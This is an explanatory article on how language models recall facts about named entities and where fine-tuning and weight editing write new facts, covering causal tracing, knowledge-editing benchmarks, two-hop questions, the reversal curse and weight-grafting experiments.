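# Where fine-tuning and weight editing write new facts: on the entity's name or at the point of answering

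## How a language model recalls a fact about a named entity

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training on large amounts of text stores many facts about people, places and companies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, GPT-2 XL (a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights) continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers usually split such a fact into three parts: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle).

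Facts change, and training texts contain errors, so developers sometimes want to put a new fact into a finished model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, such as news articles about a newly elected pope, and adjusts many or all of its weights so that it assigns those texts a higher probability. Weight editing computes a small change to selected weights, often in only a few layers, so that the model gives a new answer for one chosen fact. For example, an edit might change Lionel Messi's team from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). The edit should leave the model's other answers unchanged.

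Either way, the new fact has to work inside a network that already has its own way of recalling facts.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the name "The Space Needle" ends on the token "le". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position, so the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the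 vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

A layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions: each attention head (there are several per layer, working in parallel) computes how much weight to give each earlier token, mixes information from those positions accordingly, and adds the result at its own position. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward layer, transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. At each token, one layer therefore changes the residual stream like this:

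new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", what the layers add at "le", the last token of the name, therefore can't depend on the words that follow. MLPs process each position separately, so only attention can carry information from the name to the final token.

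The MLPs hold most of the weights in a layer, and a common way to understand them is as a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the fact that an MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector x is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of the MLP's first matrix acts as a key, and the corresponding row vᵢ of the second matrix is its value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the MLP adds to the residual stream. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" investigated what the keys match by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model and retrieving the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one recurring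 pattern for every key. In lower layers the patterns were often superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in upper layers tended to match topics, such as television shows.

A layer combines many entries to recall a fact, though, rather than reading it from one. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every entry in it.

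### One prompt, step by step

We can now follow "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the network. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes the account below as the canonical picture.

Recall begins at the entity's name. Take "The Space Needle", split into the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". In the early layers, attention at "le" collects information from the other three tokens, so that the vector there represents the whole name. The MLPs of the early and middle layers respond to this vector by adding information that training has associated with the Space Needle, such as its city. Researchers call this process enrichment. The vectors at the name's tokens make up the entity representation, and the one at the last token usually contains the most information about the entity.

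Meanwhile, the vector at the final token, "downtown", takes in the relation from the preceding words and comes to encode what kind of answer should follow, here the name of a city. The two processes run in parallel because each layer works on all positions at once.

In the later layers, attention heads at the final token, "downtown", read the enriched vector at "le", extract the attribute that fits the relation, and add it to the residual stream at "downtown". The model then outputs "Seattle".

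### Causal tracing

The first half of this account comes largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing. The method runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. The third run uses the same corrupted input, but the experimenters restore one clean vector at one token and one layer, then let the computation continue. If the correct answer returns, that vector must have carried information that mattered for it.

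Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete. According to the appendix of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the probability of the correct object averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, so the noise lowered it by about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss. They call this region the early site. A late site appeared at the final token in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer from that position.

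To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs in runs of ten neighbouring layers, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the final token, attention mattered more. In a further test, they restored a clean vector at the subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The answer therefore depends on the middle MLPs processing the subject token, but after that the model can answer without further MLP computation at that position.

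From this they proposed that, given a vector encoding the subject, the middle-layer MLPs output stored properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the final token. They also treated the MLP's whole output matrix W as a single memory satisfying Wk ≈ v, which is simpler than treating each row as a separate entry. The key vector k is the activation entering the matrix, and the value vector v is the MLP's output. Work on editing mostly uses "key" and "value" in this sense. ROME, the editor they built to test the proposal, writes a new key-value pair into a single matrix.

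Some names differ from the average. The same appendix shows that the decisive token in "Windows Media Player" is "Windows" rather than the end of the name, and that the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters does not depend on "Electric". The method also cannot show which weights supplied the information. A vector at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added, so restoring it shows only that the information is present by then.

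### Blocking attention

Causal tracing shows where information sits in a model. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how that information reaches the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They mainly used attention knockout, which meant preventing the final token from attending to chosen positions across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell.

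Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. So information about the relation arrives before information about the subject. The sizes of these effects call for some caution because GPT models depend heavily on the first token in the text. When the experimenters left the first position unblocked, blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%, but the order stayed the same.

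To see what the subject's vector contains by the time the final token uses it, they converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", although no prompt had supplied any of these words. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the effect of switching off the MLPs agrees well with causal tracing.

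Attention extracted the answer more often than the MLPs did. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the final token already had the eventual answer as its top-ranked word, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the experimenters blocked attention to the subject, the 68.2% fell to 30.2%. Attention does more than pass along the most prominent item in the subject's vector, since the answer ranked only around 1,000th there on average before a head brought it to the top. Extraction also depends on enrichment, because substituting less processed, early-layer versions of the subject's vectors lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

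In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link a token of the name to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". Part of a fact can therefore be stored in weights that act at the final token, even if the model learned the fact in pretraining. This complicates Meng and colleagues' proposal that MLPs store facts and attention transports them.

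### How well the picture has held up

Later studies keep this outline but describe a more complicated last step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined mainly Pythia-2.8b and found that the answer comes from adding several contributions, most of which would not be enough alone. Some heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. MLPs at the final token also promote answers that fit the relation. The correct answer gets the highest total because it is the one that all of these sources promote.

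The order of events has held up well in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run. Suppose Llama-3-8B is completing a prompt about the capital of France. Replacing its final-token vector with one from a prompt about the language of France starts to change the answer to "French" fairly reliably at layer 10. A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan produces "Tokyo" with similar reliability only from layer 20. Across four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. The country's identity was available much earlier at the token of its name. In early layers, patching that token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in about 2.4%.

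There is less agreement about which component contributes most in the early layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention at the last subject token contributes more in Qwen models. Park and Jo traced a larger Qwen model and found that the MLPs still contributed most, with early attention second. Both results place the early contribution at the same token, so they agree that the entity's name matters but differ on which component contributes most there.

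Facts that depend on a date are a more substantial exception. When a prompt begins "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year can change the representation of Ronaldo's name, as enrichment would suggest. But in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found a second route in all four models they studied. In this route, the final token attends directly to the year, and upper-layer MLPs turn it into a preference for one team. The models used both routes for most prompts.

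All of this evidence concerns facts that the models learned in pretraining, their original training on general text. Both founding studies used only facts that the model already completed correctly. The evidence therefore doesn't show where a later update is written, which need not be where the old fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with the success of ROME edits for 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location that tracing gave for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can thus override a fact from a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. Fine-tuning is even less constrained, because it can change the weights that act on the name, those that act at the final token, or both. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) introduced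 a method to tell these possibilities apart.

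## Two places to write a new fact, and what each predicts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the false claim that Mark Twain was born in Dublin (he was born in Florida, Missouri). When the model later completes a sentence about Twain, its answer depends on the vector it has built at his name and on what the later layers do with that vector at the final token. In simplified form:

answer = R(e, q)

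Here e is the entity representation, q is the information at the final token from the rest of the question, and R is the computation in the later layers that combines e and q. An update can change e or R.

According to the enrichment hypothesis, the update changes e. While the model processes "Mark Twain", the new weights add Dublin to the vector at "Twain", and the later layers extract it just as they would extract an old fact. If so, a model that uses the updated weights only at the tokens of the name, and the original weights everywhere else, should still answer "Dublin".

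According to the final-token recall hypothesis, the update changes R and leaves the vector at "Twain" as it was. When the model combines that vector with a question like the ones in training at the final token, the new weights turn the combination into "Dublin". The model should therefore answer "Dublin" even if the updated weights are used only at the final token.

Both changes can be present at once, and Nief and colleagues found cases in which either one was sufficient. A layer applies the same weights at every token, so knowing which matrix changed isn't enough to tell whether the fact was written on the entity's name or at the point of answering. That depends on the token position at which the change takes effect.

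Knowing which component raises the probability of the new answer doesn't show where the fact was written either. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) divided that probability into contributions from the attention and MLP of each layer. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most after fine-tuning, ROME edits, and edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers. Enrichment predicts this too, because attention still has to carry Dublin from the name to the final token.

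### Six questions about one invented fact

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for six prompts after a model is trained on the sentence "Mark Twain was born in the city of Dublin". The predictions follow from the formula above, and the last column shows which ones have been tested experimentally. Most of the experiments compared editing or training methods without measuring where the change acts. Weight grafting does measure this, but Nief and colleagues used it only on questions about a single fact.

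| Prompt | Answer if the fact carries over | Update acts at the name | Update acts at the final token | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording: "Mark Twain was born in the city of" | Dublin | Succeeds | Succeeds | Tested |
| Paraphrase: "The birthplace of Mark Twain is" | Dublin | Succeeds | Succeeds only if q resembles the q of training | Tested indirectly |
| Alias: "Samuel Clemens was born in the city of" | Dublin | Succeeds only if the alias produces a similar key vector | Succeeds if the later layers receive a similar entity vector | Tested for edits at the name, with conflicting results; otherwise only derived |
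| Two-hop, subject named: "The river that flows through the birthplace of Mark Twain is the" | Liffey | Can succeed if Dublin appears early enough | Mostly fails | Tested by comparing methods |
| Two-hop, subject unnamed: "The author of Adventures of Huckleberry Finn was born in the city of" | Dublin | Mostly fails | Can succeed | Tested by comparing methods |
| Reversed: "The American novelist born in Dublin is" | Mark Twain | Fails | Fails | Tested |

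A paraphrase changes q but leaves the subject the same, though words before the name can still alter e somewhat. If e already contains Dublin, the new wording should matter little, because the model could answer many wordings of a birthplace question before the update. If the update changed R instead, the effect of a paraphrase depends on how broadly the new weights respond. They might respond to any question about a birthplace, or only to the words "was born in the city of".

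An appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* contains an indirect test. Meng and colleagues inserted the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, once with ROME, which targets an MLP at the subject's last token, and once by fine-tuning the attention weights of a late layer. Both models repeated the claim in the trained wording. Prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the ROME model described it as the symbol of Rome, while the other model still described it as a symbol of France. This fits the predictions, but late attention is only a rough proxy for final-token recall. The fine-tuning changed that layer's attention at every position, and it limited the change in each weight to 0.001, so the edit may simply have been weak.

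An alias could favour either route, depending on how early in the network the two names' vectors become similar. A fact stored on the entity may not survive a change of name, because enrichment starts from weights that respond to a key vector computed from the tokens "Mark Twain". "Samuel Clemens" consists of different tokens, and if its key vector is too different, the new weights add nothing. Final-token recall uses the entity vector later, when earlier layers may have added the same books, dates and occupation to both names. If the two vectors have become similar by then, the changed layers can produce Dublin for either name.

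### How a model answers a two-hop question

Predictions for two-hop questions also depend on the order a model retrieves the two facts in. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this order in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed prompts it could answer by a shortcut, for example because "The spouse of Imagine is" already led to "Yoko Ono".

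To find out which entity a vector represents, they inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. This technique is called Patchscopes. In LLaMA 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, the process on correctly answered prompts looked like this:

1. The bridge entity first appeared at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine" in the example) at layer 9 on average.
2. Information about it reached the final token around layer 13.
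3. The answer first appeared at the final token around layer 16.

Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the first of these positions in only 56% of the prompts, so the model may have answered some of the other prompts differently. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a transition between the two hops, at layer 5 of the model it examined.

This order is a problem if a model can retrieve Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, because the computation has already passed those layers by the time "John Lennon" reaches the final token. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, so the second hop can't reuse the computation of the first and needs its own copy of each fact, as *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) explains.

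Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue, so that the vector passed through the layers in between a second time. They tried this on prompts that a model had answered incorrectly even though it knew both facts separately. Back-patching corrected the answers to 32 to 66% of these prompts, depending on the model and the token. This is an upper estimate of how well the method would work in practice, because they counted a prompt as corrected if any combination of layers worked.

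Longer chains don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four-hop questions on Llama 3 8B. They could decode the answer from the final token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than they could decode the first bridge entity from the subject's token (layer 5.6). They found no such inversion for two-hop questions.

### Where the new fact sits in the chain

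To complete "The river that flows through the birthplace of Mark Twain is the", the model must recall the new fact, that Twain was born in Dublin, early enough to then find Dublin's river. Enrichment can supply Dublin at "Twain" by the middle layers, which leaves later layers to find the Liffey. Final-token recall produces Dublin near the end of the network, if at all, when few layers remain to find the river. If the model relies on final-token recall, we should therefore expect it to answer wrongly with either a river from the old birthplace or "Dublin" itself.

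When the new fact is the second hop, as in "The author of Adventures of Huckleberry Finn was born in the city of", the name "Mark Twain" never occurs, so an update that acts at the name's tokens has nowhere to act. The new weights could still respond at "Finn" if the model identifies Twain there before the edited layer and in a form close enough to the edited key vector. This is the easier question for final-token recall, because the prompt ends in the trained words and Twain's identity only has to reach the final token.

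*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested both cases on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuned models answered about 30% of the questions correctly when the new fact came first and 81 to 89% when it came last. AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that writes to early MLPs at the named subject, showed the opposite pattern. It answered 46 to 53% correctly when the new fact came first and 2 to 12% when it came last, where its subject was the unnamed bridge. The fine-tuned models' errors also fit the prediction, since 25 to 56% of their wrong answers when the new fact came first were the new object, such as "Dublin" for the question about the river.

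But the 81 to 89% probably overstates how well fine-tuning handles an unnamed subject. The same models kept their correct answers for only 26 to 42% of other subjects with the same relation. A model that answers "Dublin" to almost any birthplace question would also do well on the unnamed-subject test. AlphaEdit left nearly all correct answers about other subjects intact, so its low score for unnamed subjects is easier to interpret.

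The depth of an edit also affects how well a model answers two-hop questions. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME at different layers of GPT-J. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 reduced two-hop accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% when the edited fact came first, but raised it from 3.9% to 10.0% when it came second. The drop is weak evidence for the layer order, because edits at layer 20 also failed on most rephrasings of the edited fact alone. The rise is more convincing because it occurred despite that problem.

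### The reversal curse

The reversed question can't distinguish the two routes, because both predict failure. An update that adds Dublin at Twain's name adds nothing about Twain at the word "Dublin". Likewise, if the weights produce "Dublin" at the final token after a mention of Twain, there is no reason to expect them to produce "Mark Twain" after a mention of Dublin.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this failure in fine-tuned models. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model could give the name from the description in 96.7% of cases when the training sentences put the description first, but in 0% when they put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The paraphrases didn't help, but they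 all kept the original order. The model can draw the reverse conclusion when the statement is in its prompt, so the problem is in what it learns from training on the statement. ROME edits have the same limitation, so changing both directions takes two edits.

Other training methods can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping entity names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Both approaches let the model practise predicting earlier words from later ones, so they don't show that a fact learned in one direction becomes available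 in the other without that practice.

### CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Researchers mostly test edited facts with three datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with ROME, covers changes of wording and locality. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement, for example that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow instead of Ankara. A record also includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is correct, such as other organisations based in Ankara. CounterFact has three main scores:

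- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to the paraphrases.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old object remains more probable than the new one.

These scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as successful even if the model would actually say something else.

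*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds questions from chains of two to four facts. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. MQuAKE-CF contains 9,218 chains with invented changes, and MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. The benchmark measures whether the model recalls each edited fact, whether it recalls every fact in the chain separately, and whether it answers at least one of three wordings of the full question. The edited fact can be anywhere in the chain, so an overall score can hide the difference between two-hop questions where the edited fact comes first and those where it comes last. In Shi's largest test set, the edited fact came last in 241 of 300 cases, which favours fine-tuning.

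RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), separates these cases. Its six categories are shown here for an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Category | What the model should get right after the edit |
|---|---|
| Subject Aliasing | The sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson (an alias) |
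| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling (subject named) |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (subject unnamed) |
| Logical Generalization | The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe, and other logical consequences |
| Preservation | Prince's existing sibling, Tyka Nelson |
| Relation Specificity | Prince's mother |

Logical Generalization includes reversed questions for symmetric relations such as "sibling", along with other kinds of inference, so its score doesn't measure the reversal curse alone. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

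Results on RippleEdits conflict for two of the predictions. Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% accuracy on aliases in every setting, whereas Cao and colleagues found 22 to 79% for ROME and MEMIT. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-2 with ROME, it scored about 38% in both compositionality categories, so it did no worse when the question didn't name the subject. In Cao and colleagues' tests, ROME scored 20 to 22% when the question named the subject and 0 to 4% when it didn't, which is much closer to what enrichment predicts.

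## Swapping in fine-tuned weights one token position at a time

A model's answers to different questions give only indirect evidence about where an update acts. Weight grafting, which Nief and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, tests this directly. It runs some tokens in a prompt through the original model's weights and others through the weights of its fine-tuned copy.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Keanu Reeves and Zendaya starred together in an invented film, and the prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The experiment shows whether the model needs the fine-tuned weights at "Keanu Reeves", at "with" (the final token), or at both.

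### What activation patching leaves open

Activation patching also combines two runs, but it has the same limitation as causal tracing, because the vector it replaces contains everything the earlier layers have added. If we copy the vector at "with" from layer 12 of the fine-tuned model into the original model, the original model may then answer "Zendaya". This could happen because the fine-tuned weights at "with" retrieved her name or because attention copied it from "Reeves", where enrichment had already put it, and patching doesn't distinguish between the two.

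Choosing a different layer doesn't solve this. A patch in an early layer can overwrite the information that determines what attention reads from the name, while a patch in a late layer can remove what attention has already read.

Patching can nearly answer half of the question. Copying the fine-tuned model's vectors at "Keanu Reeves" into every layer of the original model would show whether the original weights can extract the new fact from an enriched name. To answer the other half, we would have to run the fine-tuned weights at "with" after only the original weights had processed the name. We can't get this result from the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, because the fine-tuned weights processed the name in that run too.

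### One grafted pass through a prompt

Weight grafting leaves the vectors alone and changes the weights that act on them. For token position t and component c (for example, the MLP of layer 10), the model uses

W(t, c) = m(t, c) · W_fine-tuned(c) + (1 − m(t, c)) · W_original(c)

where the mask m(t, c) is either 0 or 1. If m is 0 everywhere, this is the original model, and if m is 1 everywhere, it is the fine-tuned one. In the simplest experiments, all components at a position get the same value, so each token passes entirely through one set of weights or the other.

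A test of final-token recall then runs as follows:

1. The original weights process "Keanu" and "Reeves" in all layers. They have never had any training on the invented film, so they add nothing about it. The model caches the vectors that later tokens will need for attention.
2. The original weights process "starred in a movie" in the same way.
3. At "with", the program switches to the fine-tuned weights in every layer. Attention reads from the cache that the original weights produced, and the fine-tuned MLPs transform the result.
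4. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "Zendaya" ranks high, the fine-tuned weights have found her using a representation of Reeves that lacks the new fact.

The test of enrichment reverses the assignment, using the fine-tuned weights on the name and the original weights everywhere else, including at "with", where the model extracts the answer.

The results below show that at least some mixtures work well. Every mixture could have produced nonsense for an uninteresting reason, if fine-tuning had changed the model's internal vectors so much that the original weights could no longer use them.

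### Invented films and four small models

Nief and colleagues built three datasets of 1,000 film facts each. The first paired invented films with real actors, and the second paired invented films with invented actors. The third used real films but shuffled the actors, so that the model had to overwrite facts it might already have learned. Python code randomly chose the remaining details, such as the year, genre, city and box office earnings.

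Each fact appeared in templates written like short encyclopedia articles and in five shorter templates, of which two were questions with answers and three were plain statements. An article might begin with one actor starring in a film with another, then describe the film's plot and earnings. The test prompts gave the first actor and left the second to be filled in, as in "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves? A: An actor named". Answering didn't require the film's title.

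The main measure was top-5 accuracy. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the second actor's name was among the five most probable next tokens.

The four models differ in several ways that matter for the results:

| Model | Weights | Layers | MLP type | Final-token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 2.2 billion | 18 | Gated | Strong |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 16 | Gated | Strong |
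| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 | Plain | Much weaker |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | Plain | Much weaker |

A gated MLP multiplies two transformed versions of its input together, whereas a plain one applies a simple nonlinear function to a single version.

### The name, the final token, or both

The experiments compared the original and the fully fine-tuned model with mixtures of the two.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
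|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Good in some cases, with the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL |
| Final token only | Good in some cases, mainly in Gemma and Llama 3 |
| First actor's name and final token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model |
| Every position except these two | Near zero |

The last two rows show the clearest result. Fine-tuning changed the weights used at every token, but using the changed weights on the words between the name and the final token had almost no effect on the answer. With the original weights at both the name and the final token, the model behaved as if it had never seen the fact. Recalling the fact therefore requires the fine-tuned weights in at least one of those two positions, and using them in both is nearly sufficient.

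The first two rows show that each hypothesis from the previous section holds in some cases. When enrichment alone is enough, weights that were never trained on the new fact can extract it from the name, presumably by the same mechanism they use for older facts. In other cases final-token recall alone is enough, and the name doesn't need to be enriched with the new fact. Some cases needed both enrichment and final-token recall.

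The pattern was much the same in all three datasets, which surprised Nief and colleagues. Fine-tuning might have written facts about invented people differently from facts about actors already covered in the model's training data, or an existing cast list might have been harder to overwrite.

Results varied more between models than between datasets. Gemma and Llama 3 could often recover the answer at the final token from an unenriched name, but GPT-2 XL and Pythia were much worse at this. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more flexible attention, which makes extraction easier. They also mention differences in training data, normalisation and position encoding. Position encoding can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses the same kind as Gemma and Llama 3. Depth and MLP type both split the four models into the same two groups as the results. GPT-2 XL, which has the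 most layers, also showed the strongest enrichment. Four models are too few to tell which difference matters.

GPT-2 XL and Pythia may also use a route that the experiments did not explore, in which tokens between the name and the end of the prompt extract the new fact and the final token then reads it from them. This route would still depend on enrichment at the name, since swapping in the fine-tuned weights only at the tokens in between had almost no effect.

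### Which components do the recalling

Fine-tuning on film facts teaches a model both to complete this kind of sentence with a co-star's name (the task) and who starred with whom. Grafting all weights at the final token transfers both. To separate them, Nief and colleagues compared a task model, trained on similar sentences without the facts in question, with a relation model, trained on those facts.

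One comparison used the reversal curse. The first model was trained only on sentences in which, for example, Werner Herzog came before Nicolas Cage, and the second on sentences in both orders. Both models had learned the format and been trained on the same pairs, but only the second had learned to produce Herzog when given Cage. The experimenters then moved individual components of the second model into the first, at the final token only.

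In Gemma and Llama 3, grafting the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and the attention output matrix recovered most of the missing ability, nearly as much as grafting all of attention together with the MLPs. The output matrix converts what the attention heads have read into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. The matrices that determine which tokens attention reads from and what it reads made little difference, because both models had already learned those parts of the task.

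The output matrix mattered more than expected. When the graft included only the MLPs, top-5 accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. A plausible explanation is that the new output matrix changes the vector at the final token so that it activates the right entries in the late MLPs, which then add the co-star's name. This required both of the MLPs' matrices, so fine-tuning had changed both what the MLPs respond to (their keys) and what they add (their values).

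A second experiment combined weights from three models. The base was the original model, the task model had learned the sentence format from entirely different actors and films, and the relation model had learned the tested facts. At the final token, the experimenters used the task model's attention with the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. At the first actor's name, they used only parts of the task model, so the weights acting on the name had never been trained on the fact.

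With the task model's attention at the name, this mixture reached 63% top-5 accuracy in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. Adding the task model's output matrix there raised accuracy further, while using its MLPs instead did about as well as leaving the name untouched. So even final-token recall seems to benefit from a change at the name, but the change can be generic. It probably makes the actor's identity easier to extract at the final token, without adding anything about the co-star.

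These results are compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that blocking attention damages recall more than switching off MLPs does, because the two experiments measure different things. Attention knockout shows what a model needs to answer at all, and any answer that depends on Reeves needs some information about Reeves to reach the final token. Component grafting shows which weights had to change for the model to give a new answer, once it had learned to handle the question. A component can therefore be essential for recall even if its weights don't have to change when the model learns another fact of a familiar kind.

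### Wikipedia articles and gentler training

A model trained on templates can easily associate a fact with particular wording, so Nief and colleagues also tried ordinary prose. They fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each article by a language model.

The overall pattern was the same. Using fine-tuned weights at the name and the final token recovered nearly all of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy, and using them everywhere else left the model no better than the original. But each position alone recovered less than it had with the templates, and the effects were weak enough that Nief and colleagues also reported how often the answer was among the top 50 tokens. Twenty films are a small sample, and Gemma's pretraining data could have included some information about them published before their release.

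The main experiments used training settings that made the models forget some of their earlier abilities, so the researchers repeated the experiments with a learning rate ten times lower and 10,000 extra passages of general text and film reviews. Again, the two positions did well together, but each was weaker alone.

Both checks were closer to how a developer would update a model, and both moved the results in the same direction. Heavy training on repetitive sentences may therefore partly explain the finding that either route can be enough. With a milder update, a model may more often need part of the fact at the name and part at the final token.

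### How much counts as recall

Top-5 accuracy is lenient, so it makes final-token recall look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. An appendix lists the most probable next tokens for five randomly chosen prompts in which Gemma had fine-tuned weights only at the final token. The correct name was in the top five for four of the prompts, but it came first only once. In one of those four cases, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" less than 1%, so a user would have seen the wrong name.

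The same few names, including "John", "Stephen" and "Elle", appear in several of these lists. The fine-tuned weights at the final token may therefore partly be favouring names from the training data, whoever the first actor is. This would help a correct name reach the top five even if the model didn't recall the particular pair. It can't explain every success, since a model is unlikely to suggest "Uta" for every actor.

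The appendix also has four examples for Llama 3 with fine-tuned weights at every token except the first actor's name. Although this included the final token, the correct name never reached the top five. So even in a model with strong final-token recall, some facts seem to depend on enrichment, though four examples are too few to estimate how many.

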